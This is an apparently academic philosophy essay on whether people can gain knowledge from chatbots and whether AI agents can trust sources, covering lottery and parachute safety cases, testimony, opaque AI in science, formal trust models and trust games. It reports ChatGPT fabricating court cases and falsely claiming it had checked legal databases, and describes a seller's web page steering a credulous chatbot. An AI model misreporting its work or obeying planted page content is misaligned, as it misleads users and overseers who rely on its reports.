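To support the second premise, Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw, so that it nearly fails on every jump. He thinks nobody should trust it, however good its record. He also considers someone who concludes from the odds that her lottery ticket has lost. She is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know it, because the ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. She does know once she reads the result in a respected newspaper. If a friend tore up your ticket before the draw because it was bound to lose, you would be appalled and say he didn't know it would lose.

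The lottery example supports the premise about knowledge quite well, since newspapers presumably misprint results more often than any single ticket wins. The parachute example supports the premise about reliance less well. One failure in a hundred jumps is a terrible record for a parachute, so we may be reacting to the odds rather than to the near misses. Pritchard says that skydivers carry a reserve so that disaster couldn't easily happen, not because the main parachute is unreliable. But a reserve also improves the odds. If each parachute independently fails once in 100 jumps, both fail together once in 10,000. And a skydiver should surely choose a parachute that struggles open 99.99% of the time over one that opens smoothly 99% of the time.

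So odds seem to matter more than closeness for deciding what to do. The patient can sensibly skip the ibuprofen on the chatbot's word, because going without it would do her little harm, while a serious bleed could kill her. Whether she knows anything is a separate question. Many philosophers accept that knowledge requires safety, though some, such as Stephen Hetherington, argue that it can include luck. If knowledge does require safety, the argument depends on whether a model could easily be wrong.

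### Could a model easily be wrong?

Pritchard's main evidence is that models sometimes invent claims, and even sources to support them, and present them as fact. This happens partly because pretraining rewards likely text whether or not it is true. He gives no error rates, and some of the best-known cases are old. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues report in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that in March 2023 ChatGPT dated the *Mona Lisa* to 1802, while Google Search gave 1503. The same year, a judge fined two American lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, a case Magnus discusses in *On trusting chatbots*. Developers have since replaced those systems, and the chatbot did not look anything up in either case. The cases show that models of that generation could easily be wrong when they answered without searching. To extend the premise to current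 models, someone would have to count how often they fabricate, with and without search, on the kinds of question people actually ask.

Even then, it would be hard to say which count applied to the patient, because her belief has to be safe when she forms it "in the same way", and there are many ways to describe what she did. The interaction between the two drugs is a settled fact, so only the answer could have been different. If her method was "believing whatever a language model outputs", it also covers questions about obscure court decisions and is plainly unsafe. If it was "believing this model, after a search, on a well-documented drug interaction", it may well be safe. Pritchard uses the narrower kind of description when he relies on *respected* newspapers to print *lottery results* correctly and doesn't count their horoscopes against them.

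Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions, making 2 mistakes on the 900 well-documented ones and 30 on the 100 obscure ones. Its overall error rate of 3.2% describes neither group, since the rates are about 0.2% and 30%. Magnus similarly argues that a single error rate for chatbots would be meaningless, because errors depend on the system, the month, the topic and the wording. He takes this as a reason for caution, but it is equally a reason not to call every answer unsafe.

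The description of the method can't be narrowed indefinitely, because any true answer counts as safe if the method is "believing this very answer". A sensible limit might be to count only differences that affect how the system produces its answers, such as whether it searched. Searching also replaces some of the risk of error with other risks, since the page might be wrong or the model might misreport it.

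Pritchard could also have pointed out that a chatbot normally picks each token at random, in line with the probabilities the network has calculated. Even if the right word had a probability of 99.9%, the program could have drawn another word and given the patient a different answer, with nothing else in the world changed. That is uncomfortably like a lottery. Developers can remove the randomness by making the program always take the most probable token, but a small change in the patient's wording might then have the same effect. Still, a tired doctor can also confuse two drugs, and few people conclude from this that patients cannot gain knowledge from doctors.

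Pritchard distinguishes a doctor from an AI because the doctor is trying to be accurate. But safety depends on how easily errors happen, not on why they happen. A thermometer isn't trying to be accurate either, yet people learn the temperature from it every day.

His evidence that chatbots are indifferent to truth is also weaker than it looks. He cites their readiness to take back fabrications, but in the court case ChatGPT defended its fabrications. When one of the lawyers asked whether the decisions were real, it answered that it had double-checked and found them in legal databases, which it could not consult. Perhaps it did so because he asked a question instead of alleging a mistake, in which case a model's response depends partly on how the user challenges it. A fair test on a current model would challenge its true answers as well as its false ones. If it withdrew both equally often,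 a user could learn nothing from a retraction. If it withdrew mostly false ones, that would be evidence against indifference.

Images that models badly misdescribe are also weak evidence about everyday use, because researchers usually construct them on purpose. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen describes one such case, a round, psychedelic-looking patch that makes image classifiers label almost any picture containing it as a toaster. A patient who photographs her pills is unlikely to include such a patch by accident, so errors of this kind are remote unless people start distributing the patches.

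So the argument probably shows that believing whatever a model outputs doesn't give knowledge, but it leaves open whether some narrower practice does. Pritchard allows that people can acquire knowledge with a model's help if they have independent support for its answers. A patient who reads the chatbot's answer and then finds the same warning in the pharmacy leaflet knows that the drugs don't mix. Pritchard also recommends staying alert to errors and scrutinising the answers, but this helps only users who can recognise an error.

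### Why ordinary checks work badly on chatbots

Magnus doubts that she can. When an online shop lists a product as out of stock, he believes it, although he knows such pages are sometimes wrong, and he asks whether he could believe a chatbot even to that extent. He goes through five ways people ordinarily assess claims they find online.

One is to consider whether the source is an authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be one, because it models what people say but not the world they are talking about. He imagines training a language model on everything anyone has written about chess, from game records to gossip. It might play well for a while, then make an illegal move or produce an anecdote about Bobby Fischer. An obvious objection is that researchers trained a language model on records of games of Othello, a board game, and found good evidence that it represented the state of the board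 internally. Magnus answers that this model was trained only on Othello moves, whereas a chatbot is also trained on debates about the history of the game and essays on Shakespeare's play, any of which might affect its choice of move.

That shows how irrelevant material could interfere, but not how often it does. Such interference also matters less when the chatbot isn't working from memory. Magnus says the way to get real citations is to query a database, which is roughly what a chatbot with a search tool can do. Heersmink and colleagues note that Google's Bard could already search the web in 2023.

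People also judge a source by its style. This works fairly well for human sources, because someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics. But style is a poor sign of knowledge in a system that developers have trained to write like an expert.

Checking whether the content is plausible helps a little more. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that only a handful of philosophy papers use, and it credited the name to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can reject that answer because two of those names don't match the label. An answer that sounds right may still be a guess, though. People usually say when they are guessing, but Magnus thinks a chatbot's confident or hesitant phrases are unrelated to how well founded its claims are. If he is right, this is a result of how developers trained those systems, and different training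 could change it.

A careful reader might instead test a chatbot on something she already knows and then trust it a little further. With people this works because it would be a coincidence if the other person's knowledge gave out exactly where hers did. Magnus's example shows how it can go wrong with a chatbot. When he asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, ChatGPT replied that it had no information. When he first asked about inductive risk, a related topic with a large literature, it answered fairly well and then went on to produce several paragraphs about the thesis, many of them terrible. The reader's test would have gone well, and it would also have helped to bring about the fabrication. (This was ChatGPT 3.5, and Magnus reports that the example worked until the end of 2023.)

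The last method is to compare sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is hardly better than asking once. That seems too pessimistic, since the name of an invented court case may change from one run to the next while a real one stays the same. But models trained on the same web pages can share the same mistakes. And Magnus would ask why the patient needs the chatbot at all if she is going to check a medical reference anyway.

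Magnus advises against trusting a chatbot without a reason that one could explain clearly, but he doesn't claim to have proved that chatbots can never deserve belief. He recalls that people once had similar worries about Wikipedia, which faded partly because readers got used to it and partly because Wikipedia tightened its policies. His advice is close to local reductionism, the view that a hearer needs independent grounds for believing a particular speaker on a particular subject. Anti-reductionists give human speakers more credit by default, and whether chatbots should get it too depends on whether their answers are testimony.

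### Who, if anyone, vouches for the answer

Most definitions of testimony require a communicative intention, meaning that the speaker must intend the hearer to take her words as testimony. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, presumes that current AI systems have no such intentions, though he notes that some philosophers are more optimistic. Magnus adds that trust in testimony normally presupposes knowledge and sincerity, both of which require belief.

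On the assurance view, a speaker must mean what she says and take responsibility for it. Even if the optimists are right that a chatbot can mean what it says, it is hard to see how it could take responsibility, since it may have no record of the conversation tomorrow and has nothing to lose. If we treat the model as the speaker, then nobody seems to be responsible for what the patient is told.

The developer is a better candidate for that role. A company can explain itself, pay damages and correct its product. But nobody at the company has considered the sentence the patient read, and probably nobody there has a view about her knee. The company could still sincerely vouch for the system as a whole, for example by publishing tests of its answers about drug interactions. A company declines to do even that when it puts a notice under the chat window telling users to check important answers.

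If the company does publish such tests, its testimony is about the chatbot, and the chatbot's answer is more like a reading from an instrument whose accuracy the company has certified. Heersmink and colleagues take this third approach. They call the beliefs people form from a model's output "computational beliefs", a term they borrow from Jumbly Grindrod's work on machine learning, and treat them as a kind of belief based on instruments. An advantage of this approach is that nobody needs to settle whether the model is sincere, since an instrument such as a thermometer can work without being sincere.

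But a thermometer has one scale and a known margin of error, and its reading doesn't depend on earlier questions, as a chatbot's answer can. Heersmink and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot also differs from such instruments because users can ask follow-up questions and dispute its answers. They argue that its first-person, conversational manner leads people to treat it as a kind of person and so to trust it too much. The instrument view probably describes the patient's evidence best, if someone has tested the chatbot on questions like hers. It also means she has no default right to believe the answer, just as nobody has a default right to believe an unfamiliar gauge.

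Some philosophers prefer to change the vocabulary. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller use the term "quasi-testimony", and Fintan Mallory suggests that people who talk with chatbots are engaged in make-believe, a view that leaves open whether they should believe what they read. Bell thinks that new or widened concepts do little to answer the practical questions. He proposes that philosophers model an AI system as a human testifier, much as a scientist models one physical system on another, and check which similarities matter for the question at hand.

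When choosing between two experts who disagree, a layperson can compare their track records. She can do the same with two chatbots, so chatbots are like experts in this respect. She can also ask whether one expert has staked a reputation on the answer, but that question has no clear counterpart for a chatbot. Bell's approach is useful because it makes people state such differences. It doesn't show that the patient's belief amounts to knowledge, because that still depends on how the system performs.

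### Accountable trustees in science

Scientists constantly take one another's word for things they cannot check. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that AI undermines the usual account of why this is acceptable. On that account, which she calls the necessary trust view, a biologist who lacks the training to check her collaborator's statistics has to trust him not to be careless or dishonest. This is trust in the full sense, because he could betray it. Peer review and record-keeping make it reasonable, though they depend on honest reviewers and honest records. The account also covers instruments, as long as someone understands them, because on this view people who cross a bridge trust its engineers rather than the bridge.

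Her argument is then:

1. Scientists may depend on work they cannot check only if someone can answer for it and they have good grounds to trust that person.
2. Nobody can fully answer for an instrument that nobody understands.
3. Nobody fully understands many of the AI systems that scientists now use. Their computations are too fast and complex for any person to follow, developers included.
4. So the necessary trust view cannot account for science that depends on these systems.

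Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no good account of why scientists may rely on AI systems, not that scientists should stop using them. The obvious suggestion is that scientists may rely on a system because it has been tested. She grants that this describes what scientists do, but objects that it leaves out responsibility. A system that sorts thousands of images has to settle borderline cases, and how it settles them can reflect a judgement about which mistakes are worse. If a colleague did the sorting, others could ask him to defend that judgement, but she thinks there is nobody to ask when an AI system does it. Human supervision doesn't solve the problem either, because a scientist would notice if the system labelled a seagull a toaster but might miss a subtler error.

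In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) rejects the second premise. He thinks people can take responsibility for a system by designing, monitoring and controlling it so that it works reliably, without following everything that happens inside it. Similarly, parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old causes even though they don't fully understand why he acts as he does.

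That example does not fully support Peters's argument. If the boy breaks a neighbour's window, his parents have to pay for it, but this gives nobody a reason to believe his account of how it broke. Koskinen makes the same distinction in a later response, which Peters quotes. She says developers may be morally and legally responsible for an opaque system without being able to take *informed epistemic* responsibility for its results.

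Peters's other example, which is harder to answer, is that researchers don't fully understand their own thinking either. An unnoticed assumption may affect how they sort images. If full understanding were necessary, nobody could answer for a scientist's work, including the scientist herself. Koskinen replies that a scientist can give public reasons, which others can check however she reached her conclusion. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters then asks what such reasons look like. A radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan might point to the plaques she saw, her training on thousands of scans and her record of accurate diagnoses. Explanation tools can supply something similar for an AI system by highlighting the parts of the scan that affected its output. Developers can test a highlighted region by masking it and seeing whether the system's performance drops.

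Peters concedes that these tools need much improvement, and suggests that trust can come in degrees to match. He seems right that full understanding is too much to ask. But the radiologist's reasons are good because plaques are a recognised sign of the disease. An AI system might respond to a pattern that no doctor recognises. The highlighting would then show where the pattern was without giving anyone a reason to think it indicated Alzheimer's, and the case for the diagnosis would depend on the system's track record.

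*Of opaque oracles*, another reply to Koskinen, accepts that a track record can be enough. Its example is AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The paper argues that scientists need good evidence that the system is reliable for their purpose, and need to trust the researchers who tested it, but don't need to trust anyone to understand the system. This seems the most promising answer, because it still holds people accountable, but for the tests, which they understand. It doesn't fully address Koskinen's worry about value judgements, though testers could at least report which kinds of mistake a system makes.

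There is still a question about what sort of knowledge AI gives. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) presents three claims that cannot all be true: AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge; predictions are scientific knowledge only if they are derivable from established principles; and scientific knowledge cannot be deeply opaque. The paper rejects the third, drawing on Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a whole, so no individual scientist has to grasp all of it. The second claim looks awkward to keep, since AlphaFold doesn't reveal the principles behind its success. Presumably the predictions would have to follow from principles that science already has, even though nobody has worked out how.

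A protein predictor is a much easier case than the patient's chatbot, because it answers one kind of question and laboratories can compare its predictions with measured structures. A chatbot will answer almost anything, so testing it on drug interactions would support what it says about warfarin but not what it says about her lease.

### Asking for credibility

Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, proposes a standard for advisers. He accepts that AI systems lack goodwill and so cannot be trustworthy in the way a person can, though he allows that developers can align them with ethical values. He thinks we should also want them to be *credible*. A credible expert knows her field and is truthful, but needn't care about the person she is advising. Suppose a patient is choosing between two drugs. A trustworthy adviser considers everything that bears on the patient's good, which might include her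 fear of hospitals as well as the risk of bleeding. A credible adviser tells the patient what is known about the drugs and leaves the decision to her.

Since a model may have no concern for truth, Löschke translates truthfulness into three design requirements. The model must not nudge users toward a particular choice, tell them what they want to hear, or feign expertise. To meet the third requirement, it has to indicate which fields it can address and the limits of its information.

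Only the last of these bears directly on whether she can know something by taking the model's word. In the invented example of 1,000 questions, a chatbot that declined the 100 obscure ones would cut its error rate from 3.2% to about 0.2% without learning any new facts. Believing whatever that chatbot answered might be a fairly safe policy, even for a user who couldn't tell obscure questions from the rest. But the chatbot would have to tell them apart itself, and a system that could do this perfectly would fabricate very little in the first place.

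Philosophers disagree about whether a layperson should let an expert's word replace her own reasons for or against a belief or add it to them. For credible advice from AI, Löschke favours adding, because he thinks nothing else keeps people meaningfully in control. This works well for someone who has other evidence. But the patient may have only a hunch that a drug sold without a prescription can't be very dangerous, and if she gives that hunch much weight against a well-tested chatbot's advice, she will end up further from the truth.

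## Whether an AI can trust anyone

A chatbot answering a patient's question about ibuprofen may first consult a drug database, read a hospital's web page and query the pharmacy's automated system. A language model that takes steps like these on someone's behalf is an AI agent. The agent relies on the database in Holton's sense, because it acts on the supposition that the database is right. Whether it can also trust the database, or the pharmacist who maintains it, depends on what trust requires of a truster.

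### What each account asks of a truster

A truster has to accept some risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is at least the risk that the trustee will not do what they are trusted to do, and beyond a certain point, the more the truster monitors the trustee, the less the truster trusts them. If an AI agent relies on a database for a patient's care and the database is wrong, the patient bleeds and the agent loses nothing obvious. But people often trust others with someone else's safety, as when parents leave a baby with a sitter, and the parents have something to lose because they care about the baby.

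The only thing an AI agent has at stake may be a goal it can fail to reach. An experimenter could test whether it has even that at stake by varying how much an error would matter. Suppose an agent limited to ten searches uses three to double-check a drug interaction and none to double-check the year a song came out. It is then treating an error about the drugs as worse than an error about the song. Current agents could plausibly do this, but it wouldn't show that they mind failing. Anyone who thinks vulnerability requires a capacity to be harmed will therefore want more evidence.

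Baier and Hardin hold that a truster also has a view about why the trustee will perform. To test for this, an experimenter could tell an agent about two pharmacists with identical records. One is careful because she worries about her patients, and the other because an inspector is sitting beside him this month. Once told that the inspector has left, an agent that goes only by records will keep consulting both, while one with expectations about motives should start checking the second pharmacist's answers. Language models have learned from a great deal of writing about why people do things, so the best of them would probably pass this test.

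Expecting *that* someone will do something also differs from expecting it *of* them. Margaret Urban Walker calls the second expectation normative, because it concerns what the person should do. Hawley holds that it is appropriate only where there is a commitment. An agent could show that it grasps this by complaining when a pharmacist forgets to call back as promised, but not when one who promised nothing doesn't call.

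Holton's own account of trust is harder for an AI to satisfy. He thinks a truster takes up a "participant stance", treating the trustee as a person responsible for her actions, and is ready to feel betrayed by her. A model can write that it feels betrayed, but it learned to write from people, who say this when someone lets them down. How it behaves after a trustee fails would be better evidence. Jones objected that a trustee may fail by accident, in which case betrayal is the wrong reaction. A discerning agent would therefore accept an apology from a pharmacist who mistyped a dose and stop consulting one who lied to sell old stock. This would be the behavior expected of someone ready to feel betrayed, but there is no accepted test for the feeling itself, so whether an AI can trust in Holton's sense remains open.

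Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, which involves stepping back from deliberation. Something that never deliberates, such as a pocket calculator, can't do this, so a model doesn't trust a source merely by taking whatever it reads as given. Evidence of trust would be a pattern over time in which an agent checks a new source often, checks it less as its answers hold up, and starts checking again after a bad one. Nguyen thinks limited beings need this attitude because they can't question everything, and the same applies to an agent limited to ten searches. If the agent keeps no memory between conversations, though, the habit has to be stored in its parameters through training or in notes it can reread.

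### Software agents designed to trust

Computer scientists were designing artificial agents that could trust others decades before today's language models. In 1994 Stephen Marsh proposed a formal model of trust to help software agents decide whom to cooperate with. It distinguishes three kinds of trust. Basic trust is an agent's general disposition to trust, based on all its experience. General trust is its trust in one particular agent, and situational trust is its trust in that agent for a particular job. For example, Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane. Each kind of trust has a value from −1, for complete distrust, up to but not including +1.

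To find how far agent x trusts agent y in situation α, the model multiplies three numbers:

T_x(y, α) = U_x(α) × I_x(α) × T̂_x(y).

U is what x expects to gain from the situation, from −1 to 1. I is how important the situation is to x, from 0 to 1. The last term is x's estimate of how far it can trust y in general, based on past dealings. If the product is above a threshold, x cooperates. Suppose an agent rates a pharmacy's system at 0.6 and considers asking it a question, with an expected gain of 0.8 and an importance of 0.5. Its situational trust is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, so if the threshold is 0.2, the agent asks.

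The estimate depends on temperament as well as experience. If an agent remembers two similar situations, in which its trust in y was 0.21 and 0.25, an optimist uses the higher figure, a pessimist the lower one, and a realist the average, 0.23. When y lets an optimist down, the optimist's trust falls a little, or not at all if the failure did little harm. A pessimist's trust falls sharply and recovers slowly.

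The formula has some odd results. If the question to the pharmacy becomes twice as important, situational trust doubles to 0.48, although the pharmacy is no more reliable. A threshold that rose with the stakes could offset this. Worse, two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so an agent that distrusts y at −0.5 and expects a loss of −0.8 in a very important situation ends up with a trust of +0.4. The product seems to mix trust in y with x's reasons for wanting the deal. Marsh offered the model as something for others to correct, and he informally described a trust value as the probability that x will behave *as if* it trusts y, which is close to a description of reliance.

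Marsh left +1 off the scale because it would mean blind trust. Someone who trusts blindly no longer considers the trustee, and Marsh thinks trust requires consideration. Nguyen holds nearly the opposite view, that trust begins when consideration stops. On Nguyen's view, an agent that ran Marsh's calculation before every step would not be trusting, just as a walker who tests a muddy field with her foot does not trust the ground.

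Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, object to reducing trust to a single number. They are answering the economist Oliver Williamson, who argued that the concept of trust adds nothing to the analysis of commerce beyond risk and calculation. They agree that the word would be redundant if trust were only a probability, but they think trust consists of the truster's goals and beliefs about the trustee, including the trustee's abilities, willingness, persistence and morals. These beliefs form a theory of the trustee's mind and determine how much the truster trusts. Whether the truster then relies on the trustee also depends on how much risk the truster is prepared to accept.

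One example is an anxious father whose daughter will be alone with a boy from her brother's school. He asks his son what the boy is like, rather than how likely the boy is to assault her. A theory of trust that contains only a probability can't explain why the boy's character matters and the colour of his car doesn't.

The beliefs behind a probability also affect what a truster should do. Suppose a pharmacy's system answers correctly 70% of the time. If it makes mistakes because its database is out of date, an agent can still use it for older drugs. If it makes them because the owner earns more from some painkillers than others, the agent should check its buying recommendations against an independent source. In 2000 a programmer would have had to supply most of these beliefs by hand, whereas a current language model can probably work them out from a description of the pharmacy. Of the older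 computational accounts, this one is the closest to what philosophers mean by trust, and the one that language models have done most to make practical.

Mariarosaria Taddeo's 2010 account of "e-trust" between artificial agents requires much less. In a passage that the philosopher Giubilini quotes, each agent calculates a potential trustee's success rate in actions toward a similar goal and compares it with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, an agent would trust a tool that had succeeded 188 times out of 200 (0.94) and reject one that had succeeded 170 times (0.85). It would also trust a newcomer with three successes out of three, so anyone using the rule would want to require a minimum number of trials.

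Giubilini doubts that this is trust. He borrows a case from Holton in which a climber can grab a rope or take a friend's hand. She could calculate whether the rope will hold and perhaps whether her friend is strong enough, but not whether her friend will be willing to make the effort. That goes too far, because a friend who has pulled her up fifty times has given her good evidence of willingness. Buechner (2025) makes a stronger version of the objection in *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational for Human Agents Not to Trust Artificial Agents*. In one example, Jack has done a task every time Jill asked, but she knows nothing else about him. He may have done it each time only because he felt like it, and next time he may not. A long record makes a settled motive more likely, but Jill can't tell from it whether that motive is duty or convenience.

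### Whether trusting requires a self

Buechner also argues that artificial agents cannot, in their own right, be trusters at all. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. To trust someone is to hold a normative expectation of them, and a truster must understand that the expectation is its own.
2. A truster must also trust itself, for example to do later what it now thinks right.
3. Both of these require a first-person point of view. That takes a proper understanding of "I" and "me", which only something acquainted with its own self can have.
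4. Nobody can program an artificial agent with a self, or even with a simulation of one.
5. So no artificial agent can trust in this sense.

Buechner uses a story by John Perry to show what an agent without a first-person point of view would lack. A shopper notices a trail of sugar on the supermarket floor and wonders who is making the mess. The store could describe the culprit at length over the loudspeaker without the shopper realising that the torn bag is in his own cart. Once he thinks "I am spilling sugar", he knows what to do. Buechner thinks an artificial agent can know that agent D expects something of a pharmacist, but never that it is agent D. Telling it that "me = D" would not help, because it would first have to understand "me".

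The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise, but Buechner leaves its defense to a forthcoming book. The premise also fits poorly with his earlier remark that we may never know whether digital agents can be conscious or have mental states.

The sugar story supports Buechner's conclusion less than it appears to. The shopper gains the ability to act on information about himself, and programs often have that ability. A program that reads "process 4471 is filling the disk" can compare the number with its own process number and stop writing. Buechner says that a programmer would have to foresee every such situation. This is a fair worry about an agent that follows explicit rules, but language models learn from examples, and researchers can test how well they recognise descriptions of themselves in situations that nobody foresaw. He similarly argues that an agent told that "now" is 3:05 would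 give the same answer two hours later, but a phone avoids this by reading its clock again. Buechner could reply that neither the program nor the phone *understands* anything, but his argument would then rest on understanding and consciousness, and the sugar story would add little to it.

Even for people, it is doubtful that trusting others requires trusting oneself. One of Buechner's reviewers pointed out that someone too ill to drive can trust a friend to drive her. Buechner answers that she still trusts herself to recognise that she is unfit to drive. That answer fits her case, but a toddler who runs to his mother when a dog barks seems to trust her, and it is hard to believe that he must first trust his own future self.

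Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't rule out every kind of trust. Buechner concedes that artificial agents can trust if trust is only reliance or expectation, and he doesn't discuss whether they could have an unquestioning attitude. He also suggests that a digital agent can stand in for a human member of an institution, drawing on Walker's idea of "diffuse default trust", a general background of trust in how institutions work. A hospital's chatbot might then take part in the trust between the hospital and a pharmacy, much as a signed form does, without trusting anyone itself.

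### Trust and credulity

An agent that accepts everything it reads does not trust in any useful sense. Suppose a painkiller seller publishes a web page claiming that new research has shown ibuprofen to be safe with warfarin, and the chatbot finds the page and repeats the claim to the patient without questioning it. If it would have repeated the opposite claim just as readily from any other page, it has no particular attitude to this source. Its behavior may look like Nguyen's kind of trust, but it is credulity, the blind acceptance that Marsh left off his scale. A list of bad websites would not fix this, because the chatbot would still believe every page that wasn't on the list.

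An AI agent has good grounds to rely on a dose calculator if it has checked that the calculator gave the right answer in 188 of 200 test cases and that the patient's case resembles those. This reliance also meets Taddeo's condition for e-trust. On Nguyen's account, the agent trusts the calculator only once it stops checking the record, and it is right to stop only if something would make it start again, such as an answer ten times higher than usual. An agent like this can have good reasons to trust the calculator without reviewing the evidence each time.

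A developer can also tell a model whom to believe. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, both published, include rules on how a model should treat the different parties it deals with. In both, the developer's rules generally take priority, followed by the instructions of businesses that build products on the model (which Anthropic calls operators), then those of users. Under both, a model should treat instructions found in a web page or a tool's output as information, not as orders.

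Such rules are mainly about authority, which is different from credibility. A hospital that runs a chatbot may be entitled to tell it not to discuss doses, but that doesn't make the hospital right about ibuprofen. A stranger's web page has no authority over the chatbot but may describe an ibuprofen interaction correctly. A model that confused authority with credibility could believe a falsehood because it came from someone it had to obey.

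A model may be able to trust a source even if a developer trained it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that people can't trust at will, without evidence that the other person is trustworthy, and a model following an order to trust has been given no evidence. But children learn whom to trust from their parents, and a new pharmacist uses the reference book her employer tells her to use, and we still say that they trust. Whether they do seems to depend on whether they would respond to later evidence. If the pharmacist found three wrong doses in the book and kept using it without a second thought, we would call her obedient or careless. The same test applies to a model, and it requires observing the model's behaviour, not just reading its rules.

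### Whether a model could trust a promise

Developers may want models to trust them too. Suppose a developer plans to retrain a model and promises to first consider any objection the model reveals. A model that believed this promise would have a reason to be open, but people disagree about whether it could have good grounds for believing it.

The case against an AI trusting its developer is that the developer controls almost everything the model sees. It could invent a promise and a history of keeping promises. Developers also test models with made-up scenarios, so a well-informed model should suspect that any unusual offer is a test. If the developer breaks its word, the model can't go to court, and after retraining it may not know that the promise was broken.

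A developer can make its promise in public, where employees, journalists and rival companies can hold it to its word. Reports of whether developers keep their promises also end up in the text that later models learn from. The developer therefore has a selfish reason to be honest with the present model, as Hardin's account of trust requires. Hawley's account requires only that the model believe the developer has a commitment and will meet it, whatever its motive.

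These arguments can both be right, because they concern different beliefs. A public record gives a model some reason to think that the developer keeps its public promises. It doesn't show that a particular message really comes from the developer, or that the situation is not a test. A developer that wanted its promises believed would have to address those doubts too, perhaps by marking real offers in a way that it never used in tests, even when it was tempted to make an exception.

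### What a trust game can measure

Economists use a simple game to study trust between people. The first player receives $10 and sends any part of it to the second. The experimenter triples this amount, and the second player returns as much as he likes. If the first player sends $5, the second receives $15. She finishes with $12 if he returns $7, and with $5 if he returns nothing. A purely selfish second player would keep everything, so the amount she sends is a natural measure of her trust. Researchers have also had language models play the game in text and compared their choices with people's.

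The amount sent is, alone, weak evidence of trust. Because the money triples, the sender profits on average if the second player returns more than a third of what he receives. A model that predicts it will get half of the tripled money back, and is maximising its own money, should send all $10, just as it should accept any favourable bet. That prediction is enough for trust under what Chen calls the probability threshold condition, which requires only that the truster think good performance likely enough, but it isn't enough under Baier's or Holton's account.

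A first player might also send money out of generosity. An experimenter can estimate how much by running a second version in which the other player can't send anything back. If a model sends $6 in the ordinary game and $4 in the second version, only about $2 seems to depend on what it expects in return. Descriptions of the game and how people usually play it are also common in the text language models learn from, so a model that sends $5 may be repeating the familiar answer. The model also has no use for the dollars, which usually exist only in the prompt.

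Castelfranchi and Falcone object more fundamentally to measuring trust this way. In the definitions that game theorists favour, trusting someone gives him a selfish reason to let you down. They call this the "Prisoner's Dilemma syndrome", after the game in which each player does better by betraying the other. But people also trust those who share their goals, as a patient trusts a pharmacist who also wants her not to bleed. Being trusted can also give someone a reason to do what he is trusted to do. A model could play the trust game just as people do and still handle this kind of trust badly.

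A more revealing experiment would replace the second player with a lottery that returns the same amounts with the same probabilities. A player who cares only about the odds should send the same sum to both. One who is ready to feel betrayed by a person may send different sums, because a bad lottery result could only disappoint her. If a model consistently treated the two differently, that would be some evidence of the attitude Holton describes. The evidence would be stronger if the difference also appeared in games the model could not have read about.

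## How an AI can judge the trustworthiness of others

An AI agent has to decide how much weight to give each of its sources. A chatbot looking into ibuprofen and warfarin, for example, might find a hospital page, a forum post and an article by a painkiller seller. People face the same problem every day, and they deal with it by checking a source's competence and motives before believing it. Psychologists call this epistemic vigilance.

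### Competence and motive

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that people could not depend so heavily on each other's word without checking whether informants are reliable. On this account, a reliable informant must be competent, meaning she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it with her audience. Either condition can fail while the other holds. A loving grandmother may be wrong about drug interactions, and a drug salesman may understand them but leave some out. The same person can also be reliable in one situation and less so in another. In the paper's example, you can generally trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

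It matters which condition has failed, as it did with the pharmacy system, which might be out of date or skewed by its owner's profits. The salesman is probably very well qualified, so asking about his qualifications won't expose his bias.

Sperber and colleagues distinguish vigilance from distrust and describe it as the opposite of *blind* trust. People can walk through a crowded street without fear partly because they casually watch where others are going, and they watch more closely when someone looks aggressive. Some psychologists hold that people believe what they hear by default and become critical only when circumstances call for it. Sperber and colleagues object that people would already need to be vigilant to notice those circumstances. Likewise, an AI agent that has stopped checking a reliable dose calculator has no clear way to notice when it should start checking again.

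Careful vigilance takes effort, so people also rely on quick impressions. In a study by Willis and Todorov, people rated strangers' trustworthiness from photographs, and ratings given after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings given without a time limit. The impressions were fast and stable, but not necessarily accurate. People are also bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, including lies told by three-year-olds. A language model that never sees a face may therefore be at less of a disadvantage than one would think. A source's record and interests are probably better evidence, and children start to use them early. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate and kind, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false.

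### A Bayesian model of a source

An agent can use probability theory to combine its doubts about a source with its doubts about a claim. The model below is a simple example of a kind that philosophers such as Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann have studied.

Suppose an agent reads that a new painkiller is safe with warfarin. Before reading this, it gave the claim a probability of 0.3. It thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the source is reliable, in which case the source affirms the claim if it is true and denies it if it is false. An unreliable source ignores the truth and affirms the claim half the time, as if tossing a coin. The agent can then work out how likely the source was to affirm the claim:

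- if the claim is true: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9
- if the claim is false: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1
- overall: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

By Bayes' rule, once the source has affirmed the claim, the probability that the claim is true is 0.3 × 0.9 / 0.34, or about 0.79. The probability that the source is reliable is then 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.34, or about 0.71.

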